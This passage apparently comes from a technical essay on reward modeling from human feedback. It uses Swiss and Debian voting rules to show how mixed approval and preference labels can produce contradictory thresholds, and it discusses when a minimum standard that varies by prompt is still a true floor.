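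Swiss referendums have a floor of this kind. When voters face a proposal and a counter-proposal, they approve or reject each one and also say which they prefer. A proposal needs more approvals than rejections, and the preference counts only if both pass. Camps and colleagues give an example with 100 voters in which this order of steps matters:

- 25 approve of a and reject b.
- 35 approve of both and prefer b.
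- 40 reject both and prefer b.

A majority of 60 voters approves of proposal a, 65 reject proposal b, and 75 prefer b to a. The Swiss procedure adopts a. Voters in the Debian Project, which develops a free operating system, rank a default option such as "none of the above" along with the proposals. Debian's method drops the weakest of the three majorities, the 60 who approve of a, and so adopts neither proposal.

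No pair of scores can agree with all three majorities, because a would have to be above zero, b below zero, and b above a. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on these votes, with equal weight for each person's comparison and two labels, as in Safe RLHF. The loss is lowest when a scores −0.27 and b scores 0.07. A threshold at zero then rejects a, which 60% approve of, and accepts b, which 65% reject. The developer can avoid this by training separate models for approval and preference and using them in the Swiss order.

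### When the threshold moves with the prompt

Whether a standard that differs between prompts, as in Rho and Lee's model, is still a floor depends on why it moves.

Suppose the rule is that a user must be able to rely on any factual claim in the response. A tax answer then has to be accurate throughout, while a poem about a talking whale makes few factual claims. The same rule covers both prompts, and the developer can write it down before seeing any response. It is a single minimum standard, just as a building code is one standard even though it requires stronger beams in a library than in a garden shed. A ban on revealing private addresses, by contrast, should probably be just as strict when the user asks for a poem.

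Now suppose the standard for tax questions is low because the language model is bad at them and annotators have grown used to it. If a better model answered the same prompt, the standard would rise. Such a standard measures performance relative to expectations, as a percentile does, and it is most lenient on the subjects the model handles worst, where users most need protection.

The labels alone don't distinguish these cases, but a developer can test for the difference by giving the same tax answer to two groups of annotators, after one group has seen mostly good answers to tax questions and the other mostly bad ones. If the second group accepts it noticeably more often, the threshold depends on the answers annotators have seen as well as on the prompt.
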